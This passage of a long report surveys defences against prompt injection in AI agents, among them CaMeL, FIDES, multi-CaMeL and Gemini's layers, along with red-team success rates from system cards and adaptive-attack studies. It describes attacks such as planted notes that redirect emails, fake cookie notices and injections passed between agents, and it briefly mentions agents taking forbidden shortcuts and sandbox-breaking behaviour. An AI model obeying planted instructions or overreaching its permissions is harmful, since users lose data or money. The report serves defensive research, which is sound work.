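3. To find the address, the interpreter passes the notes to another model, the reader, which has no tools. An attacker has edited the notes to say that Bob has a new address. The reader is fooled and returns the attacker's address. The interpreter accepts only an email address at this point, so the reader can't return a paragraph of instructions.
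4. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the notes. It does the same with the title, and tags the document it finds with the people who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool, which allows documents to go only to addresses the user already trusts. The attacker's address is not one of them, so the interpreter refuses or asks the user.

If the notes had contained Bob's usual address, the email would have gone out without a question.

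The program and the tags stop different attacks. Because the planner wrote a single command to send an email, nothing in the notes can add another. The program alone would have stopped the resignation letter, since a program for saving an out-of-office reply has no command to email the chief executive. But without the tags, the attacker could still have redirected the email the user asked for. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledges that his 2023 dual-LLM design had this flaw. He calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't just add more AI.

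### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. The attacks are pieces of text planted in the data the agent reads. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the attack as a success because the answer contained the attacker's words.

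Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, which make 144 pairs from 16 user requests and 9 attacks. In 97 of the pairs, the attack needs a tool or file that a program for the user's request would normally never use, so planning in advance is usually enough to stop it. Stopping the attack in the other 47 depends on CaMeL's policies. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But even when there was no attack, it completed only 18 of 48 attempts at the ordinary tasks with the policies on, or 37.5 per cent, about half its rate with them off.

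With the policies off, a few attacks got through, including some that planning in advance should have stopped. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, so whoever wrote the file could again control what the agent did.

Some later designs try to keep more of the agent's usefulness. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) lets the planning model read short summaries of what the tools return, so planted text may still mislead it. A separate program provides the protection later, by approving one exact request and refusing it if any detail, such as the recipient, has changed since approval. On GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw completed 60.8 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.1 per cent for an undefended agent, and 0.64 per cent of attacks against it succeeded.

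Garby's group recovered the lost usefulness differently. Their agent, Randori, may mark a particular piece of untrusted data as acceptable, but it must do so when it writes its program, before it reads the data. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with policies on, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had again asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to accept such data, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer do legitimate tasks of the same kind, because paying a real bill from a file requires the same permission as paying a false one.

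### Planning one step at a time

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before it sees any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system Microsoft researchers designed to let an agent choose each step as it goes. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it.

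When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. FIDES then enforces two main policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if it based the decision on trusted data, and it may send information only to people entitled to read it.

With these policies alone, an agent could do very little after opening one email from a stranger. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results behind variable names, which the planner can pass from tool to tool without reading the contents. When the planner needs information from those contents, it can query an isolated model whose answers are restricted. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if any of the last three emails contains a meeting request. The planner queries the isolated model and receives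 only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. An attacker can cause a false appointment, but can't get the planner to do something else.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. The benchmark recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected and rejected them. The next table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. Its last column covers tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent finds.

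| Setting | Undefended agent | FIDES with policies | Steps depend on findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

The two settings with the most unpredictable tasks lost the most. Some of the loss came from the model rather than the design. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, because o1 was better at working with variables it couldn't read. The tested version lacked the restricted answers, so the figures don't show how many tasks those answers would recover.

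### When protected agents talk to each other

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly use a coordinating agent that hands parts of a task to specialised ones. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built such a system from a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. They asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarising some job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

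The planted text never reached the planners of the coordinator and the database agent, and the attack did not change their programs. But the coordinator's program put the summary into a sentence addressed to the messaging agent, which treats the coordinator as its user. The messaging agent's planner therefore processed the planted text as part of its user's request and wrote a program that also emailed the details to the attacker, even though all three agents worked as designed.

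The remedy resembles a parameterised query. In multi-CaMeL, one agent calls another through two channels. One carries an instruction that the receiving agent's planner reads, and the other carries named values that the planner doesn't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data returned by a tool. For example, the coordinator's instruction can tell the messaging agent to send "the provided content" to Julie, while the summary itself is passed as a named value.

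Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of tasks without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the successful attacks without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no added protection, but the researchers caution that this may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks more than real immunity.

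They measured the effect on performance using AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in managing industrial equipment. Protecting each agent separately reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, separate protection reduced it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Most failures happened because the need for a further step became clear only after the program was running. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program that had called it continued without detecting the substitution.

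The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies for these tests, so the guarantee they demonstrated covers which actions the agents can take, but not the recipients or contents of those actions. It also applies only to hierarchies, where each agent takes orders from one above it. The researchers leave agents that negotiate as equals, such as a purchasing agent and a sales agent, to future work.

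### Agents that work by looking at a screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They normally check the screen before every action, but a planner that must never see untrusted content can't do this. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program in advance, with branches for every situation it could predict. The program repeatedly queries an isolated vision model, for example about whether a cookie notice is visible, and uses the answer to choose a branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

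The adapted system kept up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, when a task counted as completed if any of five plans worked. With a single plan, the share was 28 per cent. The system used nearly twice as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version modelled on FIDES, which consults the planner before each step, used almost thirty times as many.

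Foerster and colleagues also found attacks that stay within the plan. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The planner had included a routine for dismissing such notices, so the vision model located the fake one and the agent clicked it, which took it to the attacker's site. A policy can block an email to an unknown address, but a click at a certain point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using other models as a second check, but versions of their attacks got past both defenses.

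### Google's mixture of rules and models

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a product that relies on both fixed rules and models. In its example, a user asks Gemini why last month's electricity bill was $389. Gemini opens the utility company's website, reads old bills in the user's email, and writes scripts to analyse them. It finds that the heat pump has been switching on around 4 p.m., when electricity costs most.

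Some of the protection is ordinary software. Gemini works in an isolated virtual machine, fixed rules limit which web addresses it can open or send information to, and it hands the browser to the user at sign-in pages. Other layers use models. Classifiers scan emails and web pages for planted instructions before the planner reads them, and a component called the Action Safety Agent compares each consequential action with what the user asked for. Another component, Policy Guardian, checks commands and file changes, using rules to pass routine ones quickly and a language model to judge doubtful ones. This layer is meant to catch attacks and also the agent's own unsafe shortcuts, which CaMeL's separation of planner and reader does not address.

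Gemini's planner, unlike CaMeL's, reads the bills and web pages itself, so it can follow up a clue that nobody anticipated. But planted text that fools the planner may also fool the model that checks it, and then only the fixed rules can stop the attack. Google says it has link rules because no detector catches every injection. It reports testing the layers together against realistic attacks but gives no success rates, so the layers' combined effect is unknown.

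### What the guarantees assume

CaMeL's central guarantee is that outside text can't add an action to the planner's program, however persuasive the text is or however many times an attacker tries. Training hasn't achieved this for any model. But the guarantee doesn't cover the user's own request. If a user pastes in a prompt that an attacker prepared, as an Anthropic employee did in the company's internal exercise, the planner will treat the attacker's words as the user's.

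The interpreter also has to track data correctly, and Garby's group found a gap in how CaMeL's does this. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change. CaMeL tags a variable only when the program changes it, so "rich" stays marked as public even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. A later line could leak this by sending an email whenever "rich" is true. The planner would have to write such a program, and an outsider can't easily make it do so, but the example shows that the implementation can be flawed even if the design is sound.

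Engineers can repair a gap of this kind. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter and proved its tracking correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof holds only if developers label each source of data correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

Even a perfect interpreter will pass on a false fact if the policy allows it. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's example, CaMeL can't verify whether the department head approved the refund. Garby's group notes that four separate systems either failed on the same few cases or set them aside, and regards these cases as the limit of what data tracking can do. Such attacks are much narrower than a hijacking, because the attacker can only corrupt something the user asked for, but redirecting a payment may be all the attacker needs.

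### Who writes the policies

The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is not fully solved, partly because users must write and update security policies. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds such policies hard to think through, so he doubts that ordinary users will manage. A policy that is too strict interrupts users until they approve everything, while one that is too loose allows what Ma and Schmid call residual failures, such as a permitted action that affects the wrong person or file.

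Developers could supply good default policies, as Willison hopes. Costa and colleagues needed only three general policies for all of AgentDojo's tools, but they labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company wouldn't know in advance where attacks would come from, so it would have to guess, or distrust nearly everything and have its agents complete fewer tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three mechanisms that agents need: writing minimal, checkable policies automatically, separating instructions from data, and controlling the flow of information.

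### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Better models should reduce some of the performance loss these designs cause. A stronger planner foresees more complications and makes fewer mistakes with hidden values, which would explain why o1 did better than GPT-4o with FIDES and why the newest models lost the least under multi-CaMeL. But no planner can foresee instructions in a file it hasn't read. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete whatever is due today in a to-do app, the entries in the app determine which tools the agent needs.

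An agent can do some of this work by having the planner list the allowed kinds of task, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email, and having the isolated model pick one for each entry. An attacker who can write entries can then choose from the list but can't add to it. The protection weakens as the list grows, and a list that included every tool would give the attacker the same freedom they had with the program that followed any instruction in the file.

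A company can also control whose writing an agent reads. Meta describes a hypothetical coding agent that can access internal systems and change them without asking anyone. To stay within the Rule of Two, the agent reads only material that has been filtered according to who wrote it. It can follow instructions in that material because they come from people the company trusts. This fails if an attacker takes over a trusted person's account, and it doesn't help an assistant that has to answer mail from the public.

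## Whether attacks on agents are being driven towards zero

Designs such as CaMeL make agents less useful, so it matters how often attackers fool models that lack these protections. Optimists expect that rate to keep falling. Critics accept that the published rates have fallen, but doubt that resistance to known attacks predicts resistance to new ones.

Most of the figures come from system cards, in which AI companies report their tests of a new model. The figures are easy to misread. VentureBeat reports very different results from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. When the model worked as a coding agent, every attack failed, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. When it operated a desktop computer, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

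The last two figures are almost certainly percentages of scenarios rather than attempts, because Anthropic's later desktop tests use 14 scenarios, and 11 and 8 out of 14 give exactly those percentages. So with safeguards on, a persistent attacker eventually succeeded in 8 of the 14 scenarios, although most individual attempts failed.

The success rate of attacks on the coding agent did not stay at zero. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that 7.03 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.6. Either Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable or the test had become harder.

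### Results from July to September 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. It tests coding and desktop use with Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on the same scenarios used in the test, 40 for coding and 14 for desktop use, and Shade then makes 200 attempts at each. For the coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models, and Shade then runs unchanged against the new one. For browser use, Anthropic uses attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario.

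Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark that it built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AI companies. The benchmark is a fixed set of attacks from public competitions in which contestants tried to make agents leak private data, destroy files or send money. Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on several models. The score is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

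The next table gives results in per cent for models that reason before acting. The coding, desktop and browser columns show the share of attack attempts that succeeded. Only the fifth column includes Anthropic's safeguards against injection. The September figures come from the card that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model (month of the card) | Coding | Desktop | Browser | Browser with safeguards | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
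|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (July) | 7.03 | 7.14 | 31.5 | 0.08 | 5.5 |
| Mythos 5 (July) | 0.45 | 0.82 | 29.7 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Opus 5 (July) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 3.70 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Opus 5 (September) | 2.68 | 0.18 | 2.09 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Fable 5 (September) | 9.70 | 2.50 | 6.04 | 0.09 | 6.5 |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | 9.26 | 0.07 | 2.64 | 0 | 1.0 |

The optimists' best evidence is the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. On the same tests in July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded eight to thirteen times less often in coding, desktop and browser use. Safeguards stopped nearly all the remaining browser attacks. Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, called auto mode, has one classifier that detects planted instructions in what the agent reads and another that blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios.

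More capable models were not always more resistant to these attacks. Mythos 5 outperformed Opus 5 at exploiting software flaws, yet 29.7 per cent of the browser attacks succeeded against it without safeguards, compared with only 0.93 per cent against Sonnet 5, which is less capable than either. A company therefore can't assume that its next model will be harder to hijack just because it is more capable.

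Comparisons between July and September need more care, because the tests changed. Anthropic replaced the 129 browser scenarios with a set of 110. Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its benchmark, and the score of Opus 5, which was less than two months old, rose from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent. Anthropic had also begun running the benchmark with its filters for dangerous requests switched on, but these made no difference to Fable 5.1's score, so the new attacks are the likelier explanation for the rise in Opus 5's measured risk.

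Gray Swan also found that the model had been able to reason in some runs labelled "without thinking". The July card gave Opus 5's failure rate without reasoning on a desktop as 0.39 per cent, and the corrected figure was 3.57 per cent.

### OpenAI and the other companies

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, compared with 96.23 per cent for an earlier model. Its failure rate was therefore about 18 times lower.

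The results were less impressive against attacks from outside the company, as one would expect, since a model does best against the attacker it was trained against. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's collection, with safeguards on, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 per cent on almost the same collection, without safeguards specific to injection. That score reflects only five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs, so a few more would have changed it noticeably. Among models from other companies, the best in Anthropic's comparison was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2 per cent, and most scored between 24 and 53 per cent. The fall towards zero has therefore happened mainly in one company's models, and an agent built on a typical competitor's model still faces a substantial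 risk from attacks already in circulation.

The benchmark may also understate how vulnerable models are. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models in the competitions, so those models usually do worse, and Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that contestants did not attack. A low score thus shows that attacks written for other models seldom work on the model being scored.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

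Attackers can try again. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In July, Gray Swan's benchmark put the chance that at least one of 15 attempts against Opus 5 would succeed at 2.0 per cent. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that is 1 − 0.98^(1/15), or about 0.13 per cent per attempt. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.98^(1000/15), or about 74 per cent. A thousand emails cost almost nothing to send, so on this calculation an agent with a 2.0 per cent score has little protection.

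But the attempts are not independent. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time in July. From that, the formula predicts a success rate of 38 per cent within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0 per cent because some scenarios are much weaker than others. Repeat successes in a weak scenario don't raise the 15-attempt rate, and attacks on the strong ones keep failing.

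Opus 5's desktop results in July show this. Of 2,800 attempts, 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each would have produced at least one success in about nine of the 14. In the one weak scenario, 7.5 per cent of attempts worked, so an attacker there would probably have succeeded within ten tries.

Such clustering can only lower the estimate. In the most extreme case, attacks always succeed within 15 attempts in one scenario out of fifty and never succeed in the other 49. The chance of success is then 2 per cent whether the attacker makes 15 attempts or 1,000. So the true figure for 1,000 attempts is between 2 and 74 per cent if the attacker keeps making the same kind of attempt. It may be higher if the attacker learns from failures.

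An attacker who sends the same email to many people wants as many victims as possible and does not care who they are. If 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed, the rate against Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark, a million emails would hijack about 1,000 agents on average. He can improve on that average by testing his emails first, since anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent or install OpenClaw. He can try a thousand different emails on his own copy and send out only the one that worked.

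### A stronger attacker and a weaker substitute

Opus 5's coding result worsened from 0.56 per cent in July to 2.68 per cent in September, although the model had not changed. In September Anthropic ran the test as customers experience it, with its filters against cyberattacks switched on. When a filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack, answers it instead. A planted instruction to steal passwords may well resemble a cyberattack closely enough to trigger this switch.

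In Fable 5.1's coding test, its filters passed 95 per cent of the answered requests to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on 9.77 per cent of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled, and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. The filters were meant to guard against a different danger, but they made successful attacks more likely. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. That is ordinary engineering, and this part of the problem looks like an early bug. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing. Opus 4.8 still answers the requests that Fable 5.2 blocks.

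Gray Swan had meanwhile trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. The results on the same 40 coding scenarios were far worse. "Probes" are classifiers that look for planted instructions in what the agent reads.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
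| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

In July, an attacker had succeeded in about one of every 180 attempts on Opus 5 in these scenarios. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in nine out of ten. Substituting Opus 4.8 accounts for some of the change, but Anthropic says that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves. The low July figure reflected the limits of one attacker as much as the strength of the model.

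The probes made single attacks on Fable 5.1 fail much more often, but they protected only two more scenarios, so they would have made little difference to an attacker with 200 attempts.

A more hopeful result from the same test is that Fable 5.1 itself handled 2,826 requests and obeyed the attacker in none of them. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. This may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because it received only the requests that the cyber filter let through, and these may have contained the less aggressive attacks. If Gray Swan trained the stronger Shade on earlier Claude models, as it had trained the original, the attacks may also have worked better against Opus 4.8 than against a model Shade had not been trained on. Training Shade on Fable 5.1 with the substitution switched off would address both doubts.

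Anthropic regards this test as much easier for an attacker than real conditions, because Shade practises on the exact scenarios in the test, while a real attacker doesn't know the victim's setup and risks detection with every attempt. That is a fair objection to reading 56.87 per cent as a forecast, but it is weaker for widely sold products with standard settings, because an attacker can practise on them in private.

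Fable 5.1's weakest setting also differs between Shade and the public benchmark. On Gray Swan's collection of human attacks, a series of 15 attempts succeeded in 4.1 per cent of cases on a desktop and 0.3 per cent in coding. On the original Shade, 0.07 per cent of individual attempts succeeded on a desktop and 9.26 per cent in coding. A company that used only one set of figures to decide where to deploy its agents could choose badly.

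### Twelve defences and an attacker who knew them

In both cards, Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give false confidence, and cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025. Milad Nasr and 13 colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to do what it should refuse). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but those tests usually used a fixed list of attacks, or weak automated ones designed for something else.

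Some of the defences added instructions or markers to the text, for example by repeating the user's request after each tool result. Others retrained the model, as *Meta-SecAlign* did. Four were filters that tried to detect attacks. The remaining two relied on a hidden check. One, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent still takes the same actions, the content it read must be prompting them, and MELON stops the agent.

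Nasr's group attacked each defence with methods that repeat the same steps: propose some attacks, score how close each came to working, then keep the best and revise them. Where they could see inside the model, they calculated which changes to the text would help. They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and had another repeatedly mutate attacks to improve them. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences for a share of $20,000.

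More than 90 per cent of attacks succeeded against most of the 12 defences. The best of the four filters let through 71 per cent. MELON failed 76 per cent of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked. Together, the human contestants beat every defence they faced.

These defenses were mostly research prototypes, many of them added to models that had little resistance of their own, so the results don't carry over directly to the models of late 2026. The companies have since adopted the paper's main recommendation and trained their models against attackers that adapt. Yet the same thing happened in September 2026, when a better-trained Shade broke 40 of 40 scenarios on a model that had looked nearly immune in July. Attackers can still study each new model after the defender releases it.

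### What happened in image recognition

Several of the paper's authors had seen this before with image classifiers. In 2014 researchers at Google took a photograph that a classifier labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence, and altered its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The classifier then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to make classifiers resist them.

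Many early defences seemed to work well until researchers attacked them seriously. Defensive distillation cut the success rate of known attacks from 95 per cent to below 0.5 per cent, but in 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed new attacks that beat it every time. Two years later they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven relied mainly on hiding the information that attackers used to improve their attempts, and they defeated six of those completely and one partly. By 2020 inventors normally tested their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. Carlini, Florian Tramèr and two colleagues still broke all 13 defences they examined, because the inventors had not attacked their own work hard enough.

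One approach, adversarial training, did last. It trains a model on altered images paired with the right answers, much as AI companies now retrain agents on successful injections. In 2017 a group led by Aleksander Madry used it to train a classifier that correctly labelled about 46 per cent of a standard set of small pictures while under attack, compared with almost none for an ordinary classifier. By 2024 the best result on this test was about 74 per cent.

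This history gives the optimists some support, because defences improved and later attacks did not undo the improvement. But going from 46 to 74 per cent took seven years on pictures of ten kinds of object, and the attacker could change each pixel by only a tiny, fixed amount. An attacker who writes emails has no such limit. Defenders of text may still have an advantage that defenders of images lacked, because a computer can optimise gradual changes to a picture more easily than changes to a sentence. The precedent is more useful for deciding how to test a defence than for predicting how far defences can improve.

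### More attacks, weaker training

Retraining may be the method most likely to last, but its results depend on which attacks are used in it. Companies often collect as many as they can. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes a November 2026 study that questions this practice. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small open model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke into 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke into 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282.

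The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Under the most damaging attack, it was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. It was also easier to hijack in two of the three other setups.

The researchers attribute this to repetition in the attack tools. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it keeps reusing the trick in new words. Both tools have checks meant to enforce variety, but the checks measure wording, and RL-Hammer could pass its own by changing capital letters. A model retrained on thousands of these attacks therefore becomes very good at resisting only a few tricks.

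A difference of eight tasks in 40 could be partly due to chance, although the same pattern in three of four setups makes that less likely. The researchers also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. They don't claim that repetition is the only cause, and they haven't checked their automatic measure of variety against human judgement. The models had between 4 and 27 billion parameters, and a frontier company with better attackers might avoid the problem. Still, the study shows that the number of attacks in a company's training set is a poor measure of what its agent can resist.

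The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new technique, then trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time against two small models. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 weak tasks.

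The defence did not make agents less useful, at least in this test. One retrained model completed 64.95 per cent of ordinary tasks, up slightly from 61.86 per cent before retraining. Under one attack, an agent protected by the filter PromptGuard blocked a few more injections than PIPETTE's agent, but it finished only 16.19 per cent of its users' tasks, compared with 58.10 per cent for PIPETTE's. The filter discards any email or document that looks suspicious, along with whatever the user needed from it. An attack rate published without the rate of completed tasks can therefore make a defence look better than it is.

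### Tests by outsiders

Companies choose which tests appear in their system cards, so outside results are useful even when less detailed. *FrontierBreach* comes from PromptArmor, a security company that studies attacks on businesses. It gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and plants attacks modelled on ones the company has found in real products. Ordinary code then checks whether the attacker stole data or altered a system.

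PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It says it knows of no other benchmark that has recorded a successful attack on that model. If that is right, a buyer who relied on any other benchmark would have seen no successful attacks on a model that attackers could hijack. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding danger, but it is hard to dismiss an attack on that ground when a program has verified that it succeeded.

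Research on jailbreaks also shows that adaptation matters. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026) tested four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Almost all the successes came from attacks that rewrote the request after each refusal, usually within the first one or two revisions. Jailbreaks come from the user rather than from planted text, so the success rates don't directly measure vulnerability to injection. But the results suggest that an attacker may not need 200 attempts to benefit from feedback.

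### What a zero on a benchmark can establish

Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in none of 129 browser scenarios. If their true success rate were 2.3 per cent, the chance of no successes in 129 scenarios would be 0.977¹²⁹, or about 5 per cent, so a higher rate is unlikely. For Fable 5.1's 0 of 110, the corresponding limit is 2.7 per cent. Even a perfect score on a test of this size is consistent with attackers succeeding in one scenario out of 40 or 50.

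The calculation also assumes that future attacks will be drawn at random from the same pool as the ones in the test. But attackers look for whatever the test missed, and no number of clean scenarios gives a limit on what they will find. The September browser attacks came from testing against Opus 4.7, an older model. Their failure shows that auto mode stops attacks developed on that model, but not how it would fare against someone who spent a month trying to defeat auto mode itself.

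Some attacks also fall outside what the tests cover, such as the forged emails that deceived Claude Sonnet 4.6 by falsely claiming that the user had consented. An agent can become better at ignoring hidden commands while becoming easier to persuade with a false claim. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the model underlying Fable 5.1, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 did, although Fable 5.1 scored better on Gray Swan's benchmark.

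A zero is still useful because criminals who copy published attacks will mostly fail, and many criminals do no more than that. Others must develop a new attack, which takes skill, time or computing power and makes many small targets unprofitable to attack. That may be enough protection for an agent that sorts newsletters. But a bank's payment agent attracts people who have the resources to develop new attacks, and the evidence from coding in September suggests that they would succeed against most current models if they could practise on them.

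Measuring the effort needed to find a new attack would be more informative than measuring how often old attacks succeed. Anthropic used to pay outsiders to attack its latest model directly and published the results, and in July it was still setting up such a programme for Opus 5. If skilled people with a fixed budget needed a day to hijack one model, a month for its successor and a year for the next, that would support the optimists' view in a way that no fixed benchmark can.

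## Whether agents become dependable when nobody attacks them

Most agents do most of their work without anyone trying to hijack them. If autonomy is a structural risk in itself, some of these agents should still do harm even when the software around them works as intended. The harm could come from mistakes or overreach. Researchers study mistakes mainly with benchmarks, but they know about overreach mostly from incidents that companies have disclosed.

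### How small errors add up

Long tasks magnify small error rates. Take an agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right. If a task needs 100 steps and any wrong step ruins it, the chance of success is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that makes one error per thousand steps would finish about 90 per cent of 100-step tasks, but only 37 per cent of 1,000-step tasks. Syed and colleagues list this compounding of errors among the reasons agents need different safeguards from chatbots.

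The calculation treats every error as final, which is wrong for much of what agents do. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step, and *c* is the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, the chance of completing *n* steps becomes:

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

An agent that errs on 1 per cent of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors is left with an error on 0.1 per cent of steps, so it finishes about 90 per cent of its 100-step tasks (0.999¹⁰⁰). It would finish as many if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. This is why agents can work for hours even though individual steps often fail.

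Agents can't repair every error. An agent can rerun a failed test, for example, but it can't take back a payment. Errors may also lead to more errors. Akshit Sinha and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that language models made more mistakes when their input already contained their own earlier ones, although models that reason before answering largely avoided this. An agent also repairs only what it detects as an error, so it won't correct a forbidden shortcut that it considers legitimate.

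### Measuring reliability separately

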